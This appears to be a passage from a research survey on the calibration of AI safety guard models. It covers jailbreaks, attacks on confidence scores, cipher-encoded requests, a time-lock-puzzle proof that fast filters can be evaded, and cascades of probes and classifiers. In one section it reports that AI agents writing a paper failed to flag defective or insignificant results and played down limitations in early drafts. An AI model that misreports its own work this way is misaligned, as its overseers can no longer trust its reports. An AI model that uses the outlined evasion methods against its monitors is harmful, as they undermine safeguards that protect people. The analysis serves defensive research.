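WildGuard had the lowest ECE of the six on jailbreak prompts, 34.9%, and an F1 score of 92.8%. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a guard flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Liu and colleagues treat this pair of numbers as a warning that an accurate guard can have unreliable confidence. ECE does not show whether the confidence was too high or too low, but the F1 score limits the possibilities. If a guard correctly flags $T$ of $N$ prompts and makes $E$ errors of either kind,

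$$F_1=\frac{2T}{2T+E}=0.928,\quad\text{so}\quad E\approx0.155\,T.$$

Since $T+E$ cannot exceed $N$, the error rate is at most 13.4%, whatever the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so overconfidence can add no more than the error rate to the ECE, or at most 13.4 points. At least 21.5 of the 34.9 points must therefore come from underconfidence, where WildGuard's verdicts were right more often than its confidence implied.

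The mix of prompts could explain such a result. In a set with only harmful prompts, every "unsafe" verdict is right, so 70% confidence in a verdict is 30 points too low, though it might be exactly right in a mixed set. Liu and colleagues do not state how many of the jailbreak prompts count as harmful, but most probably do, because HarmBench collects attempts to obtain harmful answers. WildGuard might then have flagged most of the jailbreaks correctly but with low confidence. The recalibration attempts make this explanation hard to accept.

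### What recalibration repaired

Liu and colleagues tried to correct the guards' scores without retraining the guards. For temperature scaling, they chose the constant using 450 prompts from the XSTest dataset. Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. It gives the guard a blank input, in this case a single space, and treats any preference for one label as bias. It then divides each label's probability by the probability that label received for the blank input, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

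WildGuard assigns a blank input a 99.5% probability of being safe, so contextual calibration multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199 for every prompt. This raises a 1% probability of "unsafe" to 67%. Unlike temperature scaling, contextual calibration can therefore reverse verdicts.

| Guard model | Probability of "safe" for a blank input | ECE on jailbreak prompts | After temperature scaling | After contextual calibration |
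|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 69.3% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 59.6% | 57.6% | 35.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 46.2% | 44.5% | 36.3% |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 29.4% | 40.4% | 40.8% | 54.5% |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | 53.1% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 52.5% |
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 34.9% | 34.3% | 26.2% |

Temperature scaling hardly helped with jailbreak prompts. It worked better on some responses to those prompts, reducing Llama Guard 3's ECE from 20.8% to 8.8%. It also works better when the developer has examples from the same source as the prompts being classified. On WildGuardMix prompts, the temperature fitted to XSTest reduced the first Llama Guard's ECE from 28.6% to 26.0%, while one fitted to 100 WildGuardMix examples reduced it to 19.9%.

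Contextual calibration, which Liu and colleagues call "impressively effective" for prompts, lowered ECE for the five guards it pushes towards "unsafe" and raised it for the one it pushes towards "safe". This would happen in any set made up mostly of harmful prompts that the guards tend to miss. On two datasets with only harmful prompts, the method cut WildGuard's ECE to 0.2% or less, but on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where 69% of prompts are harmless, it raised WildGuard's ECE from 33.8% to 58.7%. For WildGuard, the method seems to act mainly like a lower threshold for flagging, which looks like better calibration when nearly every prompt should be flagged.

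This is also evidence that WildGuard did not flag the jailbreaks with low confidence. Multiplying the odds by 199 turns a 55% probability of "unsafe" into 99.6%, so most of the error should have vanished if nearly all the prompts were harmful. Yet 26.2% remained, and an F1 of 92.8% is too high for confident misses to explain it. The F1 and the ECE may have been computed from different verdicts or labels, and settling the question would require WildGuard's individual scores. The evidence is clearer for the first Llama Guard, whose ECE of 69.3% must include confident errors because underconfidence alone cannot produce a gap of more than 50 points.

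### Newer guards

A more recent comparison covers 13 guard models, including WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, introduce LLaDA-Guard, which does not predict a label directly. It hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can fill them in, once when told that the text is unsafe and once when told that it is safe. The difference gives a score for the text $x$, which converts into a probability:

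$$s(x)=\log p(x\mid\text{unsafe})-\log p(x\mid\text{safe}),\qquad P(\text{unsafe}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(x)}}.$$

The conversion assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so a developer would still have to correct it for real traffic.

Lek and colleagues argue that a guard trained only to produce a label can rely on one suspicious fragment and ignore the rest of the prompt. When they revealed prompts a tenth at a time, ordinary guards' scores often jumped from low to nearly certain as soon as such a fragment appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's scores rose more gradually.

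The table shows averages over several public datasets. Log loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the guard assigned to the correct label. A wrong verdict with 90% confidence contributes 2.3, and one with 99.9% confidence contributes 6.9. The last column comes from PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Guard model | ECE | Log loss | F1 | Harmless PHTest prompts flagged |
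|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8% | 0.33 | 84.9% | 12.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 0.47 | 78.1% | 5.2% |
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 0.48 | 84.8% | 23.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.7% | 1.69 | 75.8% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.48 | 82.8% | 19.8% |

Llama Guard 4's log loss is worse than the 0.69 that a guard would score by giving every text a 50% chance of being unsafe, but its ECE is lower than Qwen3Guard's. A modest number of extremely confident errors would produce this combination, and ECE alone would not reveal them.

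Lek and colleagues also plotted how often each guard was wrong with more than 90% confidence, but they didn't list the rates. LLaDA-Guard's rate is low and Qwen3Guard's is substantially higher, even though Qwen3Guard is slightly better at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones.

Excluding PHTest halves LLaDA-Guard's lead over WildGuard in average ECE, from 2.2 points to 1.1. Lek and colleagues also ran LLaDA-Guard as an ordinary guard that predicts the label, and it classified texts less accurately. But they did not report that version's calibration, so the better confidence scores could come from the underlying model or its training data rather than its scoring method. LLaDA-Guard also needs more computation, since by default it scores each text three times under each label.

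These results do not change the finding about jailbreaks, because Lek and colleagues give no separate calibration figures for them and say that their results guarantee nothing against adaptive jailbreaks. The absolute values are also not comparable across the two studies. WildGuard's ECE on ToxicChat was 19.8% in the study by Liu and colleagues but 8.0% in the study by Lek and colleagues, and on BeaverTails it was 23.2% and 12.7% respectively. Llama Guard 3's figures also differ, so rankings within one study are safer to use than the absolute values.

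A guard that checks the response as well as the prompt may still be misled by a disguised prompt. In one test, Lek and colleagues attached each of 250 safe responses to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompts, the share that Qwen3Guard classified as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points, although the responses had not changed. The increase was 31 points for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. If a guard's rating of a response depends partly on the prompt, an attack that makes the prompt look innocent could also make the response look safer.

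### Confidence as a target

If a system reviews or refuses uncertain cases, attackers can target its confidence scores as well as its verdicts. They could try to make a guard confident in a wrong verdict, so that nobody reviews it. They could also try to make it uncertain about harmless requests, which would overwhelm reviewers or block other users.

In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021), Galil and El-Yaniv made tiny changes to images that left a classifier's accuracy intact but made it more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Selective prediction, which is meant to discard the answers most likely to be wrong, then discards correct answers first. If a classifier is right on 80% of images, its most confident fifth of answers could all be wrong, and a test of overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. The attack also worked on averages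 of several networks and on SelectiveNet, a classifier designed to abstain.

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, studied attacks that distort a model's uncertainty estimate, whether or not its prediction is correct, to mislead the person or program relying on that estimate. Attacks with only this aim distorted the estimates more than attacks that also tried to cause a wrong prediction. A defence that assumes attacks will look uncertain is therefore unsafe. However, the experiments used images, which can be altered by amounts too small to see. This is impossible with words, so the results do not establish how easily someone could attack a guard that reads text in the same way.

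Language models can also state their confidence in words, for example "80% sure". Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested this mainly with Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, using general and medical questions. Changes intended to preserve the meaning of the input lowered average stated confidence by up to 30%. They also changed up to 100% of the originally correct answers, even though the attacks targeted only confidence. Most of the defences Obadinma and Zhu tried were ineffective or made matters worse.

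Those figures are maximums across many set-ups, and both main models are old. The attacks also lowered the models' confidence. An attacker might use this to flood reviewers with doubtful cases, but it is weaker evidence about whether an attacker can make a model certain that a dangerous request is safe.

The same weakness can affect the measurements, because researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a result by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant that a change of tone alone shifted such judges' preferences by up to 98%. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports that changing a response's presentation while keeping its content fooled every general-purpose model used as a judge, but not a classifier trained for the task. If a judge's labels are wrong, an ECE computed from them would mix the guard's errors with the judge's.

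### Disagreement between repeated answers

Instead of asking a model how confident it is, one can ask it the same question several times. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers differ in meaning. The method sorts them into groups with the same meaning and computes

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Five answers with the same meaning give 0, while three of one kind and two of another give 0.67. Researchers developed the measure to detect invented facts, which tend to change from one attempt to the next.

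*The Consistency Confound* (2025), by Dhruv Trehan, tested whether jailbreaks have a similar effect, since a prompt that sets a model's safety training against its tendency to follow instructions might make it refuse in some attempts and comply in others. On two benchmarks with models from the Llama and Qwen families, semantic entropy missed 85% to 98% of the cases it should have flagged. Simpler measures of consistency did better, and small changes to semantic entropy's settings altered its results a great deal. Trehan and Chopra (2026) reprint the paper's abstract and main numbers in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*.

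The detector missed harmful prompts mainly because well-aligned models refuse them in nearly the same words every time. This produces low entropy, which the detector treats as a sign of safety. The "consistency confound" accounted for 73% to 97% of the misses. A better-aligned model could therefore make the detector look worse.

Most of those misses did no harm because the model had refused, and a developer could recognize the refusals by reading them. The danger is that a model that gives the same harmful answer five times also has an entropy of zero. Entropy is low whether the model always answers a harmless request, always refuses a harmful one, or always answers a harmful one. Disagreement among the answers may still justify a second look, but agreement is not evidence that a request is safe.

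For this paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the idea and planned the experiments, and Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the code and the text. Trehan and Chopra estimate the AI share at 95% or more for everything except the hypothesis, and at 50% to 95% for that. The original plan was to build a working detector, but after the first experiment failed, one of the agents proposed studying the failure instead. The agents did not flag defective outputs and statistically insignificant results until people stepped in, and early drafts played down the limitations.

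Agents4Science, a conference for research led by AI, accepted the paper as one of 48 from 254 valid submissions. Its human reviewer found it technically sound but limited in scope. The paper tested a simplified version of semantic entropy and compared it mostly with simple baselines, so it does not rule out better versions. But any version that ignores what the answers contain would still have the logical problem with agreement.

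Other detectors add that information. *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes* (Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) trains probes to predict an entropy score that accounts for the safety of the answers, which also avoids generating several answers for each request. *NegBLEURT Forest* (2025) compares a model's answers with expected safe behaviour and flags outliers. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) instead tracks changes in entropy inside the model as it processes a prompt. In three models, these changes separated jailbreaks from most harmless prompts, but much less well from the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench, the hardest set tested.

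### Confident misses and doubtful ones

Suppose two guard models each rate 10 of 100 harmful requests as more likely safe than unsafe. The first gives those 10 a probability of harm between 10% and 40%, and the second gives them 0.1%. Their F1 scores could be identical. If answering a harmful request is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the system refuses any request with a probability of harm above 1%. It would then refuse all 10 requests with the first guard model and answer all 10 with the second.

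A 90% confidence cutoff is therefore too low for identifying dangerous errors. If a guard assigns a request a 95% probability of being safe, the remaining 5% probability of harm is five times the 1% threshold, so the request is refused. Harmful requests get through only when the guard assigns them a probability of being safe above 99%. Temperature scaling with a constant of 2 would raise a harm score of 0.1% to 3.1%, which is enough for a refusal, but it would be no better than lowering the threshold.

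Errors made in doubt also do harm. If an attacker made a guard doubtful enough to refuse 10,000 harmless requests, that would be as bad as about 100 harmful answers in this example. These refusals could be a larger problem than confident misses for petty scams, but not for biological weapons, where confidently letting through one harmful request could do more harm than all 10,000 refusals.

Such a miss would barely change the ECE. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, 10 confident misses can add at most 0.001 percentage points to the ECE of the guard's verdicts. A more useful test would have testers try to lower the scores of known attacks, then count how many score below the refusal threshold for each kind of harm. This count does not depend on the number of harmless requests in the test set, so it avoids the ambiguity in WildGuard's 34.9%.

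## Whether uncertainty signals survive encoded inputs

A guard model can interpret the text of an ordinary jailbreak even when it misclassifies the request, but it may be unable to decode a request written in a cipher. Its score should ideally show that uncertainty, but many guards classify such text as safe, and a few classify it as unsafe for reasons unrelated to its content.

### Strange inputs and harmful inputs

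An input is strange if it is unlike the text a classifier normally sees. Conf-Guard, for example, measures strangeness as distance from ordinary conversations. Strangeness is different from harmfulness, since the household chemicals question is harmless even in a cipher, and a plain request for help poisoning a relative is harmful but not strange. Strangeness is evidence of harm only to the extent that people with bad intentions use strange inputs more often than other people do.

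A monitor could look for either signal in three places:

| Where the monitor looks | Strangeness shows if | Harmfulness shows if |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the request | the encoding looks unusual | the guard can decode it |
| The protected model's activations | the input produces unusual activations | the model understands the request |
| The output | the model answers in code | the answer is in plain language, or the guard can decode it |

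To find out which signal a classifier uses, researchers need to test it on both harmful and harmless encoded requests. A classifier that flagged every encoded request would get a perfect score on a test that contained only harmful ones. Few available tests include harmless ones.

### What guards do with text they cannot read

*OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) translated seven English safety benchmarks into 52 other natural languages and 20 ciphers. Llama Guard 1 was 70% accurate in widely used languages and 16% accurate in ciphers. Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell from 82% to 25%.

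These figures look like detection rates, but they are average accuracies on benchmarks that contain few harmless prompts. Five of the seven consist only of harmful prompts, and about half the prompts in the other two are harmless. If a guard flags a share $d$ of harmful prompts and clears a share $s$ of harmless ones on every benchmark, its average accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{7}\left(5d+2\cdot\frac{d+s}{2}\right)=\frac{6d+s}{7}.$$

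Llama Guard 1's score of 16% is close to the 14% a guard would get by flagging nothing. If it cleared all the harmless prompts, it caught only about 2% of the harmful ones. A guard that flagged everything would score 86%.

One older guard, Aegis Guard Defensive, scored 83% on ciphers, but flagging every input would have scored higher, so this is not good evidence that it could read them. Liu and colleagues' test with a blank input suggests that the guard tends to answer "unsafe" whatever the input. The table shows the probability of "unsafe" that each guard gave to a blank input, alongside its accuracy in the study by Verma and colleagues.

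| Guard model | Probability of "unsafe" for a blank input | Accuracy in widely used languages | Accuracy in ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 70.6% | 88.1% | 83.2% |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | 46.9% | 83.4% | 44.2% |
| Llama Guard 1 | 24.5% | 69.9% | 16.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 82.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 1.1% | 75.3% | 16.2% |
| WildGuard | 0.5% | 81.4% | 16.5% |

The guard that leans towards "unsafe" when given empty input also flagged most ciphers, and the four that lean clearly towards "safe" let nearly all of them through. Guards would produce this pattern if they fell back on a default when they couldn't interpret the text. The evidence is suggestive at best, because there are only six guards and several are closely related. But if this explanation is right, a guard's verdict on a cipher depends more on its training than on the request.

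The fallback score may not look uncertain either. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) tested a small, fast classifier on 100 harmful prompts in one standard encoding. It flagged 7 of them at its threshold of 0.25, and the average score across all 100 was 0.09. The 93 prompts it missed must have averaged about 0.08 or less, so a rule that sent scores near the threshold to a reviewer would probably have missed most of them too.

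Newer and larger models do better. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 100 harmful requests. Five were general-purpose language models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The sixth was TypeSafe AI's JEV, a model that returns probabilities for questions the developer sets in advance. When the requests were translated into Chinese, each judge let through 8% to 14% of those it had stopped in English. On four character-level encodings, JEV let through at most 10%, and on one that uses look-alike characters it let through none.

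These rates leave out requests that a judge had already missed in plain English. JEV stopped 79 of the 100 in plain English, so a 10% rate means it still stopped about 71. The language models also changed their decisions on 5% to 9% of unchanged requests when the team resent them, so some of the apparent effect of translation may be chance. In a first run, the translation model had silently refused 43% of the requests, which made the language models look much more vulnerable to translation than JEV. That gap disappeared once every request had a real translation.

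It is unclear whether the judges recognized harm or just unusual input. One preset question is whether a message tries to get round the assistant's rules, and a judge could reasonably answer yes for any encoded message. Li and colleagues did not test harmless encoded requests. JEV flagged 27% of harmless requests in plain English, so it could also reject a large share of harmless encoded ones.

### Reading harm from activations

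A model may already have decoded a request, so an activation probe protecting it doesn't have to. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. The probes update their score at every token, so they can interrupt a response. In earlier probes of this kind, a few high-scoring tokens determined the result, which caused false alarms when scientists used technical terms that also appear in dangerous requests.

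The new probe looks for more evidence than a single term. If $z_t$ is its score at token $t$, it first averages the scores over the latest 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}z_{t-k}.$$

During training, the score for a whole conversation is the average of the eight highest values of $\bar z_t$. Classifying a conversation as harmful therefore requires eight suspicious windows of text. Training also penalizes sharp variation among suspicious windows, but only in harmless conversations. Harmful conversations can contain suspicious passages that are far apart, and He and colleagues found that the penalty suppressed useful evidence in them.

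Requiring eight windows is a weaker condition than it sounds, because all eight could come from a single short passage. A new window begins at every token, so neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, and one token with an extreme score raises 16 windows at once. The penalty discourages such spikes, and the combination raised the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B from 97.4% to 98.2% on the biological test sets. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless conversations, it caught about 36% more harmful ones than the earlier method.

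Technical terms in harmless prompts still caused errors. He and colleagues wrote 448 plainly harmless prompts that mention dangerous organisms or toxins, for instance in crossword clues or spelling questions. Every probe did worse on these prompts, as did a language model fine-tuned as a classifier. Most of the probes also wrongly flagged players' requests for advice about a video game in which the aim is to spread a virus.

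The team then tested the probes on five ciphers that Llama 3.1 8B could not read. For each cipher, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on encoded versions of ordinary chats and on examples that explained the cipher, but they did not retrain the probes. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five ciphers, where 50% is no better than guessing.

| Probe | Before the model learned the cipher | After |
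|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 57.0–63.2% | 96.6–98.8% |
| Attention | 57.3–67.2% | 96.5–98.9% |
| Earlier streaming probe | 61.7–66.2% | 96.5–98.9% |
| New probe | 61.3–64.2% | 97.1–98.9% |

The paper's headline figure is 98.85% for encoded text, compared with 99.90% for plain text. The new probe averaged about 62% before the model learned the ciphers and 98.3% afterwards. The older probes improved by almost as much, so detection improved because the model learned to read the ciphers, not because the new probe looks for evidence in several windows.

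Even with an AUROC of 98%, the probe could have a practical weakness. The chance that it scores a harmless conversation above a harmful one rose from 0.1% in plain text to 1.7% in the ciphers. He et al. do not report how many encoded attacks the probe catches when it may flag only 1% of harmless conversations, which matters more when harmful requests are rare.

### Why detection follows the model's understanding

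A probe adds up activations with fixed weights, so it can only detect information that the model has already put into a usable form. A model's activations represent the meaning of plain English text, but little more than the sequence of characters when the text is in a cipher the model doesn't know. The AUROC of about 60% may come from features such as length and punctuation, which some ciphers leave visible. Once the model has learned the cipher, it turns the characters into much the same internal representation as plain text, and the probe's original weights work again.

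Results for natural languages fit this account. A probe that He and colleagues trained only on English had an AUROC of 99.7% in other languages. Verma and colleagues built a classifier, OMNIGUARD, on the layer of Llama 3.3 70B where English sentences and their translations have the most similar activations. OMNIGUARD generally did better in languages where the model could classify film reviews as positive or negative.

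OMNIGUARD scored 73% on ciphers. If it caught the same share of harmful prompts on every benchmark, that share was between 69% and 85%, depending on how many harmless prompts it flagged. Its training data included harmful and harmless prompts in 8 of the 20 ciphers, so training was unlikely to teach it that ciphers are harmful in themselves. But its accuracy was fairly high even in some languages where the model could hardly judge the reviews. It may have picked up a partial understanding in those languages, or it may have flagged too many prompts, which would raise its benchmark scores.

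If a model can't read a request, a probe will miss the harm in it, but the model can't give much useful help either, so $H$ in the cost rule is close to zero. The dangerous requests are those the model can read but whose harm the probe can't detect. A model may understand just enough of a cipher to answer while its activations give the probe only a weak signal. It could also decode the message step by step as it writes. A probe applied only to the prompt would then run before the message was decoded, while one that kept running during the response might still catch the harm.

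### A test on other ciphers

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tests probes on a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. It considers attackers who use a company's fine-tuning service to teach a hosted model a private cipher. A probe trained on four ciphers detected 96.8% to 99.5% of harmful requests in three other ciphers, one of them from a family not used in training. A standard moderation filter detected almost none.

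A probe trained only on plain text generalized poorly to ciphers, but adding a single family of ciphers to its training data improved it greatly. This seems to conflict with the work of He and colleagues, whose plain-text probes did not need ciphers in their training data.

The choice of measure could explain part of this. He and colleagues report AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank requests, whereas *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* reports accuracy at a threshold. Suppose a probe scores harmful requests at 0.9 and harmless ones at 0.1 in plain text, and a cipher lowers these scores to 0.3 and 0.05. The AUROC is still 100%, but a threshold of 0.5 now misses every harmful request. The cipher would have preserved discrimination but not calibration. To restore calibration, a developer would need labelled examples in the cipher, which an attacker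 has no reason to provide.

A more serious problem is that all the encoded requests in this test were harmful. The harmless requests were in plain text and went to models that had not learned a cipher. A probe could therefore have scored well by treating every cipher as harmful, which would explain its sudden improvement after its first family of ciphers. The study also found 100 independent directions in the activations that each separated the two groups perfectly, and concluded that models represent harm in many directions. But the difference between ciphers and plain text could also produce that many directions. At least some of them do seem connected with harm, because steering along them made the model answer a plainly worded harmful request.

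The experiment by He and colleagues is better evidence that a probe can detect harm inside a cipher. They apparently encoded both harmless and harmful messages, so the probe could not separate the two by how unusual the text looked. But their result covers only one small model, five simple ciphers and one kind of harm. Neither study tested attacks designed to fool the probe itself.

### Requests that look ordinary

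*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* tests ciphers that visibly scramble a message and two that hide it inside text that reads normally. A separate Anthropic model, used as a monitor and instructed to reject encrypted messages, caught every harmful request in the scrambled ciphers but only 81% and 46% of those in the latter two. The fine-tuned models themselves caught 87% to 89% of the requests in the latter two when asked to check them, although an attacker could use the fine-tuning to sabotage that check.

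Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that a filter much faster than the model cannot solve this problem in general. Their proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to create but takes a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. In the standard version, the solver must calculate

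$$r^{2^t}\bmod n,$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret prime numbers. Without the primes, the only known way is to square a number $t$ times in a row. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Cryptographers think that no comparable shortcut exists for anyone else, but this is an assumption.

The proof has four steps in outline:

1. An attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. To anyone without enough time to solve the puzzle, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits.
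2. A program that writes innocent prompts uses random bits to choose its words. The attacker gives it these bits instead, and it writes a prompt that looks innocent.
3. The model works back from the prompt to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.
4. If a fast filter could tell this prompt from an innocent one, it could also tell the attacker's bits from random ones. That would contradict the assumption about the puzzle.

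A fast filter cannot identify such a prompt as unusual or harmful. The theorem rules out distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, but a filter could still be calibrated by giving every prompt from this source the same score, equal to the share that is harmful.

Ball and colleagues prove that such a model can exist, not that current models are like this, and a model would have to be built to carry out the third step. They accept that their model is contrived, but point out that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. A model that has learned a private cipher is already a small step in this direction, because it shares a secret with the attacker. They also prove that if the attacker and the model share a secret key, even a filter more powerful than the model cannot distinguish the prompts in any feasible time. This stronger result needs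 only the weaker assumption that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

The first theorem does not rule out a monitor as capable as the model, since that monitor could also solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues object that a developer who had a trustworthy monitor this capable could use it to answer users and drop the untrusted model. This objection is fair when the model comes from an unknown source. It is weaker when a developer trusts a model enough to offer it to the public but expects some users to trick it, because a second check by an equally capable model could still catch some of the tricks.

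Their results also don't cover monitors that read the model's activations. The probe that He and colleagues tested has about 262,000 parameters, compared with 8 billion for the model, and could never decode a cipher by itself. It works because the model does the decoding. A monitor can therefore be small if it has access to the right information, though this isn't guaranteed to work every time, since somebody could train a model to hide what it has decoded.

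### Attackers can change the base rate

Suppose a system receives 1,000 encoded requests that its model can decode but its guard cannot, and 10 of them are harmful. If nothing available to the guard distinguishes those 10, it should assign every request a 1% probability of being harmful. These scores are calibrated, even though they don't help identify which requests are harmful.

If answering a harmful request is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the threshold for refusing is a 1% chance of harm, so refusing all 1,000 requests is as bad as answering them all. Suppose attackers then send 980 more harmful requests in the same form. Of the 1,980 unreadable requests, 990 are now harmful, so the estimated chance that any one of them is harmful should rise to 50%. The system should then refuse them all, even though the 990 people with harmless requests have done nothing differently.

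Attackers can also lower the estimated share of harmful messages by sending harmless encoded ones. If they add 9,000 of these to the original 1,000 messages, only 10 in 10,000 are harmful. The estimate falls to 0.1%, and the system answers everything, including the 10 harmful requests. Harmless messages are easy to produce, so limits on each account would help more here than a better guard.

A developer cannot determine the base rate of harmful requests from traffic alone. When the number of unreadable requests rises from 1,000 to 1,980, the harmful share could be 50% if attackers sent all the new ones, or 0.5% if programmers did. Telling these cases apart requires labels, and nobody can label a request without decoding it. The severity is also unknown. An unreadable request could concern a rude limerick or a nerve agent, so the system cannot apply a stricter threshold to more dangerous topics.

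### Refusing, decoding or judging the answer

The simplest policy is to refuse everything that the guard can't read, as in the theories that protect a system by abstaining on all unfamiliar inputs. This makes sense if few honest users send such text, or if the potential harm is extreme. But it also refuses requests from programmers who paste in encoded data and, if the guard is weak, from people who write in less common languages. In tests by Verma and colleagues, Llama Guard 1 was only 41% accurate in such languages. The policy also misses any encoding that looks like ordinary text.

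Decoding the request first works very well when the system knows the encoding. In the test by Ahmed and colleagues, decoding raised the share of harmful prompts that their classifier flagged from 7% to 100%, and the average score from 0.09 to 0.63. Decoding added less than a tenth of a millisecond. The harmless prompts in the test were all plain text, so the false refusal rate for harmless encoded requests is unknown. But a classifier that checks the decoded text could allow some harmless requests that a ban on all encoded input would refuse. The main limit is that a decoder for standard formats can't decode a private cipher.

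When a request is unreadable, a developer can wait for the answer and have the guard check that instead. If the answer is in plain language, the guard can see the topic, the level of detail and much of the severity, however well they were hidden in the request. The developer also doesn't have to estimate how many unreadable requests are harmful. The guard should probably judge the answer by itself, because Lek and colleagues found that some guards' ratings of a response change with the prompt attached to it. The disadvantages are the computation spent on answers that nobody will see and the delay while the guard checks each answer.

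A guard that reads the model's replies stops working if the model replies in code too, as the fine-tuned models in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* did. A system could withhold any reply that its guard can't read. That would inconvenience honest users less than refusing unreadable requests, since most people who paste in encoded text would accept an explanation in plain language. Ball and colleagues prove that output filters can fail as well, but in their construction the harm in an answer becomes apparent only after a computation too long for any practical filter. That might be true of an answer with hidden long-term consequences, but not of a usable recipe for poison. A more realistic gap is a reply hidden in ordinary-looking text, where a probe on the model's activations may be the only one of these monitors that can detect anything.

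## Escalation, cautious estimates and agreement between models

When a guard's score leaves real doubt about a request, the system doesn't have to refuse or answer on that score alone. It can pass the request to a better judge, act on the highest plausible estimate of harm, or answer only if several models would give nearly the same answer. Each option uses information beyond the original score, so an attacker has to manipulate that information as well, though this is sometimes easy.

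### Passing doubtful requests to a language model

A classifier cascade runs a cheap classifier on every input and an expensive one on only some of them. Kramár and colleagues built one from an activation probe and a Gemini model that they instructed to judge whether a request is a cyberattack. If $s(x)$ is the probe's score for request $x$, the verdict is

$$\begin{cases}\text{harmless} & \text{if } s(x)\le\tau_1\\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1<s(x)<\tau_2\\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s(x)\ge\tau_2.\end{cases}$$

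These are Chow's three regions, with a language model as the reviewer. The team tried many pairs of thresholds on validation data and kept those with the best trade-off between error and cost. Its error measure gives the rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. Because attacks are rare, each missed attack still counts for more than each false alarm. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a harmful answer counts as about 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal.

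The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. When the cascade passed about 8% of cases to the language model, it had a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone. The team also reports that a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Passing on 8% of cases should cost about a twelfth as much as using Flash for every case, so the reported saving probably comes from a cascade that passes on closer to 2%. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

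Escalating more requests than at the best setting raised the error again, so the probe must have classified some requests more accurately than the other classifier. The results for each classifier alone show where they differ.

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmless cybersecurity requests flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
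| Plainly worded attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |

Kramár and colleagues made the stories by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite each attack once, without telling it whether the result got past a classifier. A more elaborate version that gave the attacking model feedback was not significantly better. The fairly simple disguises still got past each classifier at least a fifth of the time. The team states that its techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and cites other research arguing that such a reduction may be impossible.

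### A cascade under heavy red-teaming

Anthropic's version has had a tougher test. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system in which a probe monitors every conversation while the model responds. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the final score is a weighted average of their two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's. The probe has no upper threshold at which it can block an exchange by itself. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, but the system would have refused only 0.05% of all exchanges. The classifier therefore cleared roughly 99% of the exchanges it received, which is why the probe's threshold could be so low.

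Testers looked for jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table compares four successive systems.

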